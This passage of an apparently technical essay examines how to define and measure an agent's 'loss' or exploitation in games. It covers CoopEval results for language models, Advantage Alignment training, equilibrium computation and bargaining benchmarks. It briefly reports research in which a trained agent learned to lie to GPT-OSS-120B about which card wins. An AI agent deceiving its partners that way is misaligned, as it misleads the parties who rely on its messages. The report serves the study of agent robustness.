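| Lowest | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

X is ahead on divided losses only with the risk-dominant references. To see why, write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the reference payoffs in the stag hunt and the dilemma. X gains $1/r_1$ on Y in the first game and loses $0.8/r_2$ in the second, so it comes out ahead only if

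$$r_1 < 1.25\, r_2$$

Moving from the risk-dominant to the highest-welfare references doubles $r_1$ and halves the weight of the game where X does better. Moving from the risk-dominant to the lowest references halves $r_2$ and doubles the weight of the game where Y does better. Neither agent has changed its play, and an evaluator who saw only the final averages could not tell what caused the reversal.

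Dividing by something that doesn't depend on the reference avoids this problem. Using the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in each game, which is 4 in the stag hunt and 3 in the dilemma, gives the same ranking under every reference, with Y ahead by less than 0.01. The ranking still depends on how the evaluator makes the two games comparable, but no longer on which equilibrium they choose as the reference.

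### Using each agent's self-play payoff

With an adversarial partner, the losses of permanent defection and tit-for-tat differ by 0.2 under any shared reference. The difference grows to 1.2 when each agent's reference is what it earns with a copy of itself, as in MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure. Permanent defection earns 1 both in self-play and against the adversary, a loss of 0. Tit-for-tat earns 2 in self-play and 0.8 against the adversary, a loss of 1.2. The difference grows by 1 because tit-for-tat earns 1 more than permanent defection in self-play.

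A self-play reference can also reverse a ranking within a single game. An agent that cooperates with probability 1/4 in every round, regardless of history, averages 1.25 with a copy of itself and 0.75 with a partner that always defects. Its loss is therefore 0.5, less than half of tit-for-tat's. Yet tit-for-tat earns more with a copy of itself, with an adversarial partner and with a best-responding partner, against which the random agent also gets 0.75. The random agent has a smaller loss only because its self-play payoff is lower.

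As a way of choosing between agents, a self-play reference therefore favours the ones that cooperate badly with themselves.

### CoopEval's two reference points

The payoffs in the running prisoner's dilemma come from CoopEval, a benchmark Tewolde and colleagues designed to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. CoopEval uses four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the one with the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

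The experiments combined each game with several mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players meet again. Under reputation, players change partners but see records of past play, either the partner's own record or a longer one that also covers the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, and under contracts, they can agree on payments that depend on each player's actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

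Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the models saw the previous three rounds. The researchers ran 15 rounds instead of ending play at random, and gave later rounds less weight to match the continuation probability of 0.8.

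They then rescaled the payoffs in each game so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates, and averaged over the four games. The table gives the average for the six models when all are equally common, and again after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common. Tewolde and colleagues didn't calculate the second figure for reputation.

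| Mechanism | Models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain the cooperative payoffs in equilibrium, and everyone defecting is still an equilibrium. Both ends of the scale are therefore equilibrium payoffs in the repeated games, and a score measures an agent's distance from each.

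The bottom of the scale is the lowest equilibrium. In all four games, a player can guarantee the everyone-defects payoff by defecting, and the others can hold the player to that payoff, so no equilibrium gives a lower one. The top is a highest-welfare equilibrium. In the trust game, the total is just as high if the second player keeps everything, so the sum alone doesn't identify the equal split. If players can choose only between reciprocal cooperation and permanent defection, cooperation is also risk-dominant in the three two-player games.

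Claude scored 0.624 under repetition. Its loss was therefore −0.624 (a gain) against the lowest equilibrium and 0.376 against the cooperative one. The table shows where the 0.376 loss came from.

| Repeated game | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates | Claude's average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.812 | 0.81 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.182 | 0.36 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 3.344 | 0.45 |
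| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 9.229 | 0.87 |

The shortfall of 0.376 is a loss against a mixed group of partners, not a measure of exploitability. Claude's partners were the six models in the study, including Claude itself, and they were neither playing to lower its payoff nor best responding to it. Some opened with defection in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma even under repetition, which lowered the score of every model they played.

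Claude's score depended on its partners. After the simulated selection process made less cooperative models rarer, Claude scored 0.810 against the resulting population, which halved its shortfall to 0.190. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests with deceptive or exploitative adversaries as ongoing work. Until those results are available, CoopEval provides little evidence about guaranteed payoffs.

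Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 come closest to showing exploitation. A negative score is a loss against the lowest equilibrium payoff, and therefore against every other. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o scored −0.132, and −0.335 against the population that selection produced. It still cooperated about half the time in most games, while the others defected. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, its average payoff was 0.722, but it could have secured 1 by always defecting.

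At the other end, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.138 under contracts without reasoning and 1.055 with it. Payments under a contract cancel out, so a group's total can't exceed the total from full cooperation, and when one player scores above 1, another has to score below it. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.776, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.846, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by refusing to sign and then defecting, but that figure has a margin of ±0.624, so it might reflect one bad contract.

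Agents can also beat the cooperative payoff with a mediator instead of a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, Claude averaged 2.083, while mutual cooperation pays 2. Only defecting against a cooperator pays more than 2, so Claude must have done that at least occasionally.

Without a mechanism, the upper reference point is not an equilibrium payoff in any of the four games, because everyone defecting is the only equilibrium. GPT-5.2's one-shot score of 0.143 is a gain of 0.143 over that equilibrium, and its shortfall from 1 is measured against an outcome that rational players wouldn't reach. In the stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues used as a baseline, the upper reference point is an equilibrium payoff even in a single round, and it appears to be 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.417 in one round and GPT-4o averaged 3.250, so their losses against the stag equilibrium were about 1.6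 and 1.8. Repetition cut these losses to about 0.2 and 0.6.

CoopEval's scale also affects how much each game counts in the average, as in the example of agents X and Y. Rescaling divides by the difference between the two reference payoffs, which is 0.5 in the public goods game and 6 in the trust game, so one point of payoff in the public goods game counts as much as twelve in the trust game. To check whether this matters, we can divide each payoff by the cooperative payoff instead and average again.

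The order of the six models stays the same under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, Qwen and the reasoning version of Gemini swap fourth and fifth place, but they were originally only 0.005 apart. The reversal between X and Y is possible, but this benchmark's ranking is not sensitive to it. Tewolde and colleagues also report deviation ratings, which rank the models without using either end of the scale.

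### "Exploited" as earning less than the partner

Other work uses the word "exploited" without naming any equilibrium. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adjusts reinforcement learning so that an agent learns to help its partner after good recent results of its own and to stop helping after bad ones. They trained eight separate copies of Qwen-2.5-7B for each game.

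Their most complex game is Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning card and 1 to the other. Both send a message and then propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their proposals. Both do best over time by being honest and letting the player with the winning card take everything, which pays each about 50 per round.

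Piche and colleagues write that greedy agents slightly exploit theirs, with the greedy agents earning 30.0 and theirs earning 26.2. Here, an agent counts as exploited if its partner earns more than it does in the same match. The paper also reports what several kinds of agent earned when playing with their own copies, so we can calculate losses against other references. Below, "cooperators" are agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

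| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's lead | Loss against mutual greed (27.5) | Loss against own self-play | Loss against cooperators' self-play (49.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 33.1 | 10.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Cooperator | Advantage Alignment | 37.1 | 7.8 | −9.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.4 |

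Mutual greed is the natural low reference here. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, worth 27.5 on average, and a partner who does the same can keep anyone from averaging more. So 27.5 is both the security value and the payoff when both players are greedy. The trained agents' avoidable loss is therefore 1.3 a round, about a third of the partner's lead. The other two columns mostly measure how much better the agents could have done with a different partner.

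The labels disagree most in the third row. Piche and colleagues say that their agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators, and the agents do finish 7.8 ahead. But the cooperators earn 37.1, far more than greedy agents earn against each other, so they gain relative to the lowest reference, though they lose 12.8 relative to the payoff from full cooperation. Which description is right depends on whether the cooperators' realistic alternative was a greedy partner or another cooperator.

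The averages also include two failed training runs out of eight, in which the agents ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5 both in self-play and with greedy partners, the six successful runs averaged about 46 in self-play and 25.8 with greedy partners. Their avoidable loss would then be about 1.7 instead of 1.3.

Piche and colleagues list the lack of a worst-case guarantee as a limitation and note that such a guarantee is not straightforward to define in general-sum games. In Trust-and-Split the security value is easy to find, as the argument about asking for all ten coins shows. A particular trained model's guaranteed payoff is much harder to calculate, because its worst partner might send any message.

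Instead, they tested the agents with partners that were still learning. They froze one of their agents and trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against it, and the new agent learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to lie about which card beats which, and GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell as training went on.

These learning partners are trained only to maximise their own reward, so they approximate best-responding partners. Against such partners the trained agents are robust, because the partner's best reply is to cooperate. A partner trained to minimise the agent's reward would be closer to an adversarial one, and it might find messages that a partner maximising its own reward would never try.

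## Finding the equilibria, and reporting a range

The equilibria of the running games are easy to work out by hand. In a larger game, an evaluator has to search for them, and some reference equilibria take far more computation to find than others.

### The cost of finding each reference

Linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums, can find the security value in time polynomial in the number of actions. Finding even one Nash equilibrium is harder. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, note that this problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which explains why none of the algorithms that economists proposed was guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

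Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is harder still. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) showed in *Nash and correlated equilibria* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a given payoff. Most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can always solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove several such results with a construction that turns any logical formula into a symmetric two-player game. A player can name a value for one of the variables, such as "*x* is true", or choose one of several other actions, including a safe one called *f*. It is always an equilibrium for both players to choose *f*, with a payoff of 0 each. If some set of values makes the formula true, there is also an equilibrium in which both players pick at random from those values, with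 a payoff of 1 each. There are no other equilibria. For example, if the values leave part of the formula false, the players would switch to another action that gives 2.

A fast algorithm for finding the highest-welfare equilibrium of every such game could therefore also quickly decide whether any given formula can be true. The choice of welfare function makes no difference, since both players prefer 1 to 0. Approximating doesn't help either, because an algorithm that always reached at least 1% of the best total would have to find the equilibrium with payoff 1 whenever it exists. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2008), prove that certain properties of an equilibrium are hard to maximize even approximately.

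An evaluator could also accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a little by deviating. Algorithms that take only slightly longer than polynomial time can find one. But according to *How hard is it to approximate the best nash equilibrium?*, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one with high total payoff in a two-player game is unlikely to exist.

A small change to Conitzer and Sandholm's game shows that the lowest equilibrium payoff is hard to find too. Suppose each player gets an extra 3 whenever its partner chooses *f*. This changes no best response, so the equilibria stay the same, but the equilibrium where both choose *f* now pays each player 3, while any other equilibrium still pays 1. A player's lowest equilibrium payoff is then 1 if the formula can be true and 3 if it can't. The security value is an easily computed substitute. It is never above the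 lowest equilibrium payoff, so an agent that earns less than its security value has a loss against every equilibrium.

Finding the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-by-two game takes a couple of multiplications. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten use a "tracing procedure", which starts from an easy game $G_0$ in which each player simply responds to its initial beliefs about the others. It then changes the payoffs gradually into those of the real game $G$:

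$$G_t = (1 - t)\,G_0 + t\,G$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the procedure follows a continuous path of equilibria to an equilibrium of $G$. In the stag hunt, this is the adjustment that led from the observer's expectations to the hare equilibrium. The path is direct because hare is the best choice at every $t$.

In larger games, such paths can be extremely long and double back on themselves. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete even with two players. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit, and they are at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result also makes the choice hard to audit, because anyone can check that a proposed outcome is an equilibrium, but there is no obvious short proof that it is the one the procedure selects.

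For the focal equilibrium, the cost lies in gathering evidence about what the players expect.

Equilibria are easier to find when the game is repeated. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player repeated games with long-run average payoffs. It uses the folk theorem, which reduces the problem to finding the players' security values and a mix of outcomes that gives each player more than its security value. The players can sustain that mix by threatening to hold each other to their security values. A linear program can also find the long-run equilibrium that is best for one player, by maximizing that player's average payoff while the other gets at least its security value.

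### When training finds the equilibrium

Many games are too large to write out as a table of payoffs, so researchers build a smaller version by training strategies. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) describes a common method, policy-space response oracles. Each player starts with a few strategies. The method simulates them against each other, finds an equilibrium of this small game, trains a best response for each player, adds it to that player's strategies and repeats. It stops when neither player can gain from a new strategy.

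The starting strategies and the rule for breaking ties largely determine which equilibrium the method finds. In the stag hunt, if both players start with only hare, the best response to hare is hare, so the method stops at once with a reference payoff of 2. If both start with only stag, it stops with a reference payoff of 4.

The training objective also affects which equilibria are found. Wang and Wellman studied a game in which two players take turns making offers to divide items that they value privately. Normally, training maximizes the player's own payoff. When they added the product of both players' payoffs to the objective, the method found equilibria with a higher average total payoff over 15 runs. Adding only the partner's payoff also raised the total, and worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the player's own payoff and 0.2 on the partner's.

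An agent's score against a trained equilibrium therefore also depends on choices made in training. Repeating the training from many starting points would show how much those choices matter, but might still miss the best or worst equilibrium.

### Reporting the loss against both ends

An evaluator can report the loss against both the player's lowest-paying and highest-paying equilibria instead of choosing one, and call the agent exploited only if the loss against the lowest-paying one is positive. The loss against the highest-paying one shows how much larger the loss could be with a different reference.

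In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the lowest equilibrium pays the player 1. In the player's best equilibrium, the partner always cooperates and the player defects in almost half of the rounds, which pays a patient player almost 2.5. With the continuation probability of 0.8, the player can get exactly 2.5 by defecting in rounds 1, 2, 5, 9 and so on. This schedule puts enough of the defections early that the partner's later payoffs keep it cooperating.

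| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Loss against lowest (1) | Loss against best (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Adversarial | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | Best-responding | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Permanent defection | Either | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unconditional cooperation | Either | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

With an adversarial partner, tit-for-tat is exploited, but its loss of 0.2 comes only from cooperating in the first round. If the continuation probability were 0.99, the loss against the lowest equilibrium would be 0.01 and tit-for-tat would still be labeled exploited, so the rule needs some tolerance for small losses. With a best-responding partner, the range runs from a gain of 1 to a loss of 0.5, and tit-for-tat is not exploited.

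A range can settle some arguments. The lone Llama agent in the diner's dilemma, for example, has a positive loss at both ends.

But the width of the range depends only on the game and the role, not on how well the agents play. It is 1.5 in the repeated dilemma, 2 in the stag hunt and 8/3 for the row player in Bach or Stravinsky. On the Bargaining Table board where a player's equilibrium share can be anything from 0 to 12, an agent that gets 6 has a loss anywhere between −6 and 6, which gives the evaluator almost no information. Finding the two ends of the range is also NP-hard in matrix games.

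### Using correlated equilibria to find the ends

Correlated equilibria avoid the computing problem. A mediator draws an outcome from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Following the shared coin in Bach or Stravinsky is an example.

The condition is easy to write down. In the stag hunt, let $p_{SS}$ be the probability that the mediator tells both to hunt stag, and $p_{SH}$ the probability that it tells the row player to hunt stag and the column player to hunt hare. A row player told to hunt stag obeys if

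$$4\,p_{SS} + 0\,p_{SH} \ge 3\,p_{SS} + 2\,p_{SH}$$

The conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibria that give a player the highest and lowest payoffs. Gilboa and Zemel showed that the questions that are computationally hard for Nash equilibria are typically easy for correlated equilibria.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so the range of correlated equilibrium payoffs contains every Nash payoff. If an agent earns less than the lowest correlated equilibrium payoff, it also has a loss against every Nash equilibrium. That lowest payoff can't fall below the security value, because a player could ignore the mediator and play its security strategy.

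The range of correlated equilibrium payoffs is 2 to 4 in the stag hunt and 4/3 to 4 for the row player in Bach or Stravinsky, the same as the range of Nash payoffs. The two ranges can differ in games with more actions. One example, a version of a game due to Lloyd Shapley, is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0 and both get 0 in a tie. In its only Nash equilibrium, each player picks each move a third of the time and expects 1/3. But if a mediator picks each of the six outcomes without a tie equally often and tells each player only their own move, both expect 1/2 and neither gains by disobeying. A player told to play rock, for example, knows that the other player has paper or scissors with equal probability, so rock wins half the time and no other move does better.

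The correlated equilibria of this game give each player a payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent that averages 0.4 therefore does better than it would in the only Nash equilibrium, but has a loss of 0.1 against the best correlated one. If the players have no mediator or shared signal, they cannot reach 1/2, so the upper end of the range is misleading.

The linear program also needs one probability for every combination of actions, which means 10,000 for two players with 100 actions each, but $10^{20}$ for ten such players. Coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear their instructions, need fewer constraints. They also allow more outcomes, so the range can be even wider.

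### Ratings based on an equilibrium

An evaluator who mainly wants to compare agents could rate them instead of measuring their losses. Each agent is then treated as a strategy in a larger game whose payoffs are the agents' average results against each other. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) defines a strategy's payoff rating as the average payoff it earns when the players follow a chosen equilibrium and the mediator assigns that strategy.

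They recommend a coarse correlated equilibrium close to the strictest one. The strictest one makes the smallest average loss from deviating as large as possible. Among the equilibria close to it, they choose the one that spreads probability most evenly over the outcomes. In the stag hunt, the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium has both players hunt stag with probability 2/3 and both hunt hare with probability 1/3. A player who always hunts stag instead loses 2 in a third of cases, and one who always hunts hare loses 1 in two-thirds of cases. Both lose 2/3 on average, and no other distribution makes the smaller of these two losses larger.

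The payoff ratings are therefore 4 for stag and 2 for hare. They still depend on choosing an equilibrium, since strictness and evenness are another rule for choosing one. They also assume that the partner coordinates. In chicken, the payoff rating favors daring because the other player yields in the chosen equilibrium. A plain average over the partner's two actions would favor yielding.

*Deviation Ratings*, a 2025 paper by Marris, Liu and colleagues, uses the cost of deviating as the rating itself. The algorithm works as follows:

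1. Find the distribution over outcomes that makes the largest gain from deviating to any strategy as small as possible, using a linear program.
2. Give the strategies that reach this largest gain that number as their rating, and hold it fixed.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

A strategy's rating is the average change in a player's payoff from always playing that strategy instead of following the equilibrium, so it is never positive. The ratings are unique, though several equilibria may give the same ones. They also don't change when someone adds a copy of an existing strategy, so a developer can't improve an agent's rating by adding many copies of an opponent or a task that suits it.

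Marris, Liu and colleagues applied the method to language models' results on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, as of August 2024. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses the task and gains when the models' scores differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for the top rating, and each was especially good at a different task. Marris and colleagues consider such ties a strength, because without further assumptions there is no good reason to rank one specialist above another.

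In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare both have a deviation rating of −2/3. Stag's payoff rating, based on the same equilibrium, is 2 higher than hare's. A tie is reasonable if we want to know which strategy a player would lose more by committing to, but it doesn't show which agent is easier to exploit.

Deviation ratings can also fail to distinguish a social dilemma from a game without one, because they don't change if a player gets a bonus or penalty that depends only on the partner's action. In a single round of the running prisoner's dilemma, suppose we subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever its partner cooperates. Defecting then always gives a player 1 and cooperating always gives 0, so neither player affects the other's payoff and there is no dilemma. In both versions, defecting is rated 0 and cooperating is rated −1. This is a limitation for benchmarks of cooperation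 such as CoopEval, where Tewolde and colleagues report deviation ratings alongside average payoffs.

### A game with one reasonable equilibrium

In a few games, an extra requirement leaves only one equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium if the second player threatens to reject anything less. But rejecting a positive offer costs the second player money, so the threat isn't credible. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring each player to play a best response after every possible move, so the first player takes almost everything.

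Ariel Rubinstein extended this to bargaining with no fixed end in 1982. The players take turns proposing a division, and each player's share loses value with every round of delay. Write $\delta_1$ for the fraction of its value that the first proposer keeps each round and $\delta_2$ for the other player's fraction. Let $x$ be the share that the first player keeps when it proposes, and $y$ the share that the second player keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other exactly what the other could get by waiting one round:

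$$1 - x = \delta_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \delta_1\, x$$

Solving these gives

$$x = \frac{1 - \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1 \delta_2}$$

If each player's payoff keeps 0.9 of its value each round, the first player gets about 53%. An evaluator can use this share as the reference payoff without choosing between equilibria or finding a range. But few games allow this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both reciprocal cooperation and permanent defection are subgame perfect.

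The share can also be sensitive to the players' patience. If $\delta_1$ is 0.99 and $\delta_2$ is 0.999, the first player gets about 9%, but swapping the values gives it 91%. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) builds a bargaining agent on this formula and has to limit its shares to between 30% and 70%, because patience values near one led it to demand the whole sum or nothing. When the partner's patience was hidden, the agent had to estimate it, and one demand from an opponent raised its estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. If the agent's own value were 0.9, that change would lower its reference share from 69% to 47%.

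### How people and models depart from it

People often reject low offers in the ultimatum game. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that, in several studies, language models do the same unless told to act as purely rational maximizers.

*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of two-player economic games in which players can exchange messages, provides more detailed evidence on bargaining. Its public data cover about 80,000 games between 13 language models, according to *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026). In a competition based on GLEE, agents bargained with a mix of people, other AI agents and the organizers' programs. The results come from individual teams' entries, so they apply to the opponents those teams met and don't cleanly separate people from models.

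Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, estimated the smallest share that opponents would accept. When a payoff kept 0.95 of its value each round for their own agent, a typical AI opponent for whom it kept 0.8 accepted offers above about 28% of the sum, and one that lost nothing by waiting accepted offers above about 51%. Rubinstein's formula gives these opponents 17% and 100%. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for games with a known final round, but the share opponents required clearly rose much less with patience than the theory predicts.

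These differences distort the loss. Against the less patient opponent, the agent's reference payoff is 83% of the sum, but it can usually get at most about 72%, so its loss is at least 0.11 however well it bargains. Against the fully patient opponent, its reference payoff is 0 and it can get nearly half, so its loss can be almost −0.5.

Opponents also seem to have treated an even split as special. In one group of games, they accepted 83% of first offers of exactly half the sum and only 61% of offers of 48%. This gap looks more like the effect of a focal point than of a calculation about patience.

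Playing only the equilibrium did badly in the competition, which ranks each payoff against other payoffs in the same setting. Srivastava and Aqlan replayed recorded games with different versions of their agent. Even in replays where every opponent move came from the records, the equilibrium-only version scored 418 to 678 rating points below their final agent, or about 5 to 8 percentile points. A version that always insisted on an even split did about as badly. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the replayed opponents don't react to changes in the agent's play. When they tested a different change both live and by replay, the effect looked about twice as large in replay.

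An evaluator might instead use the payoffs that agents actually get in the competition as the reference, but those can change quickly. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, found that the same named opponents accepted 45% of their near-equal offers at first and 33% 18 hours later. Near the end of the competition, their main agent's bargaining rating rose to 2,431 and then fell by nearly 400 points within a day, although its policy hadn't changed.
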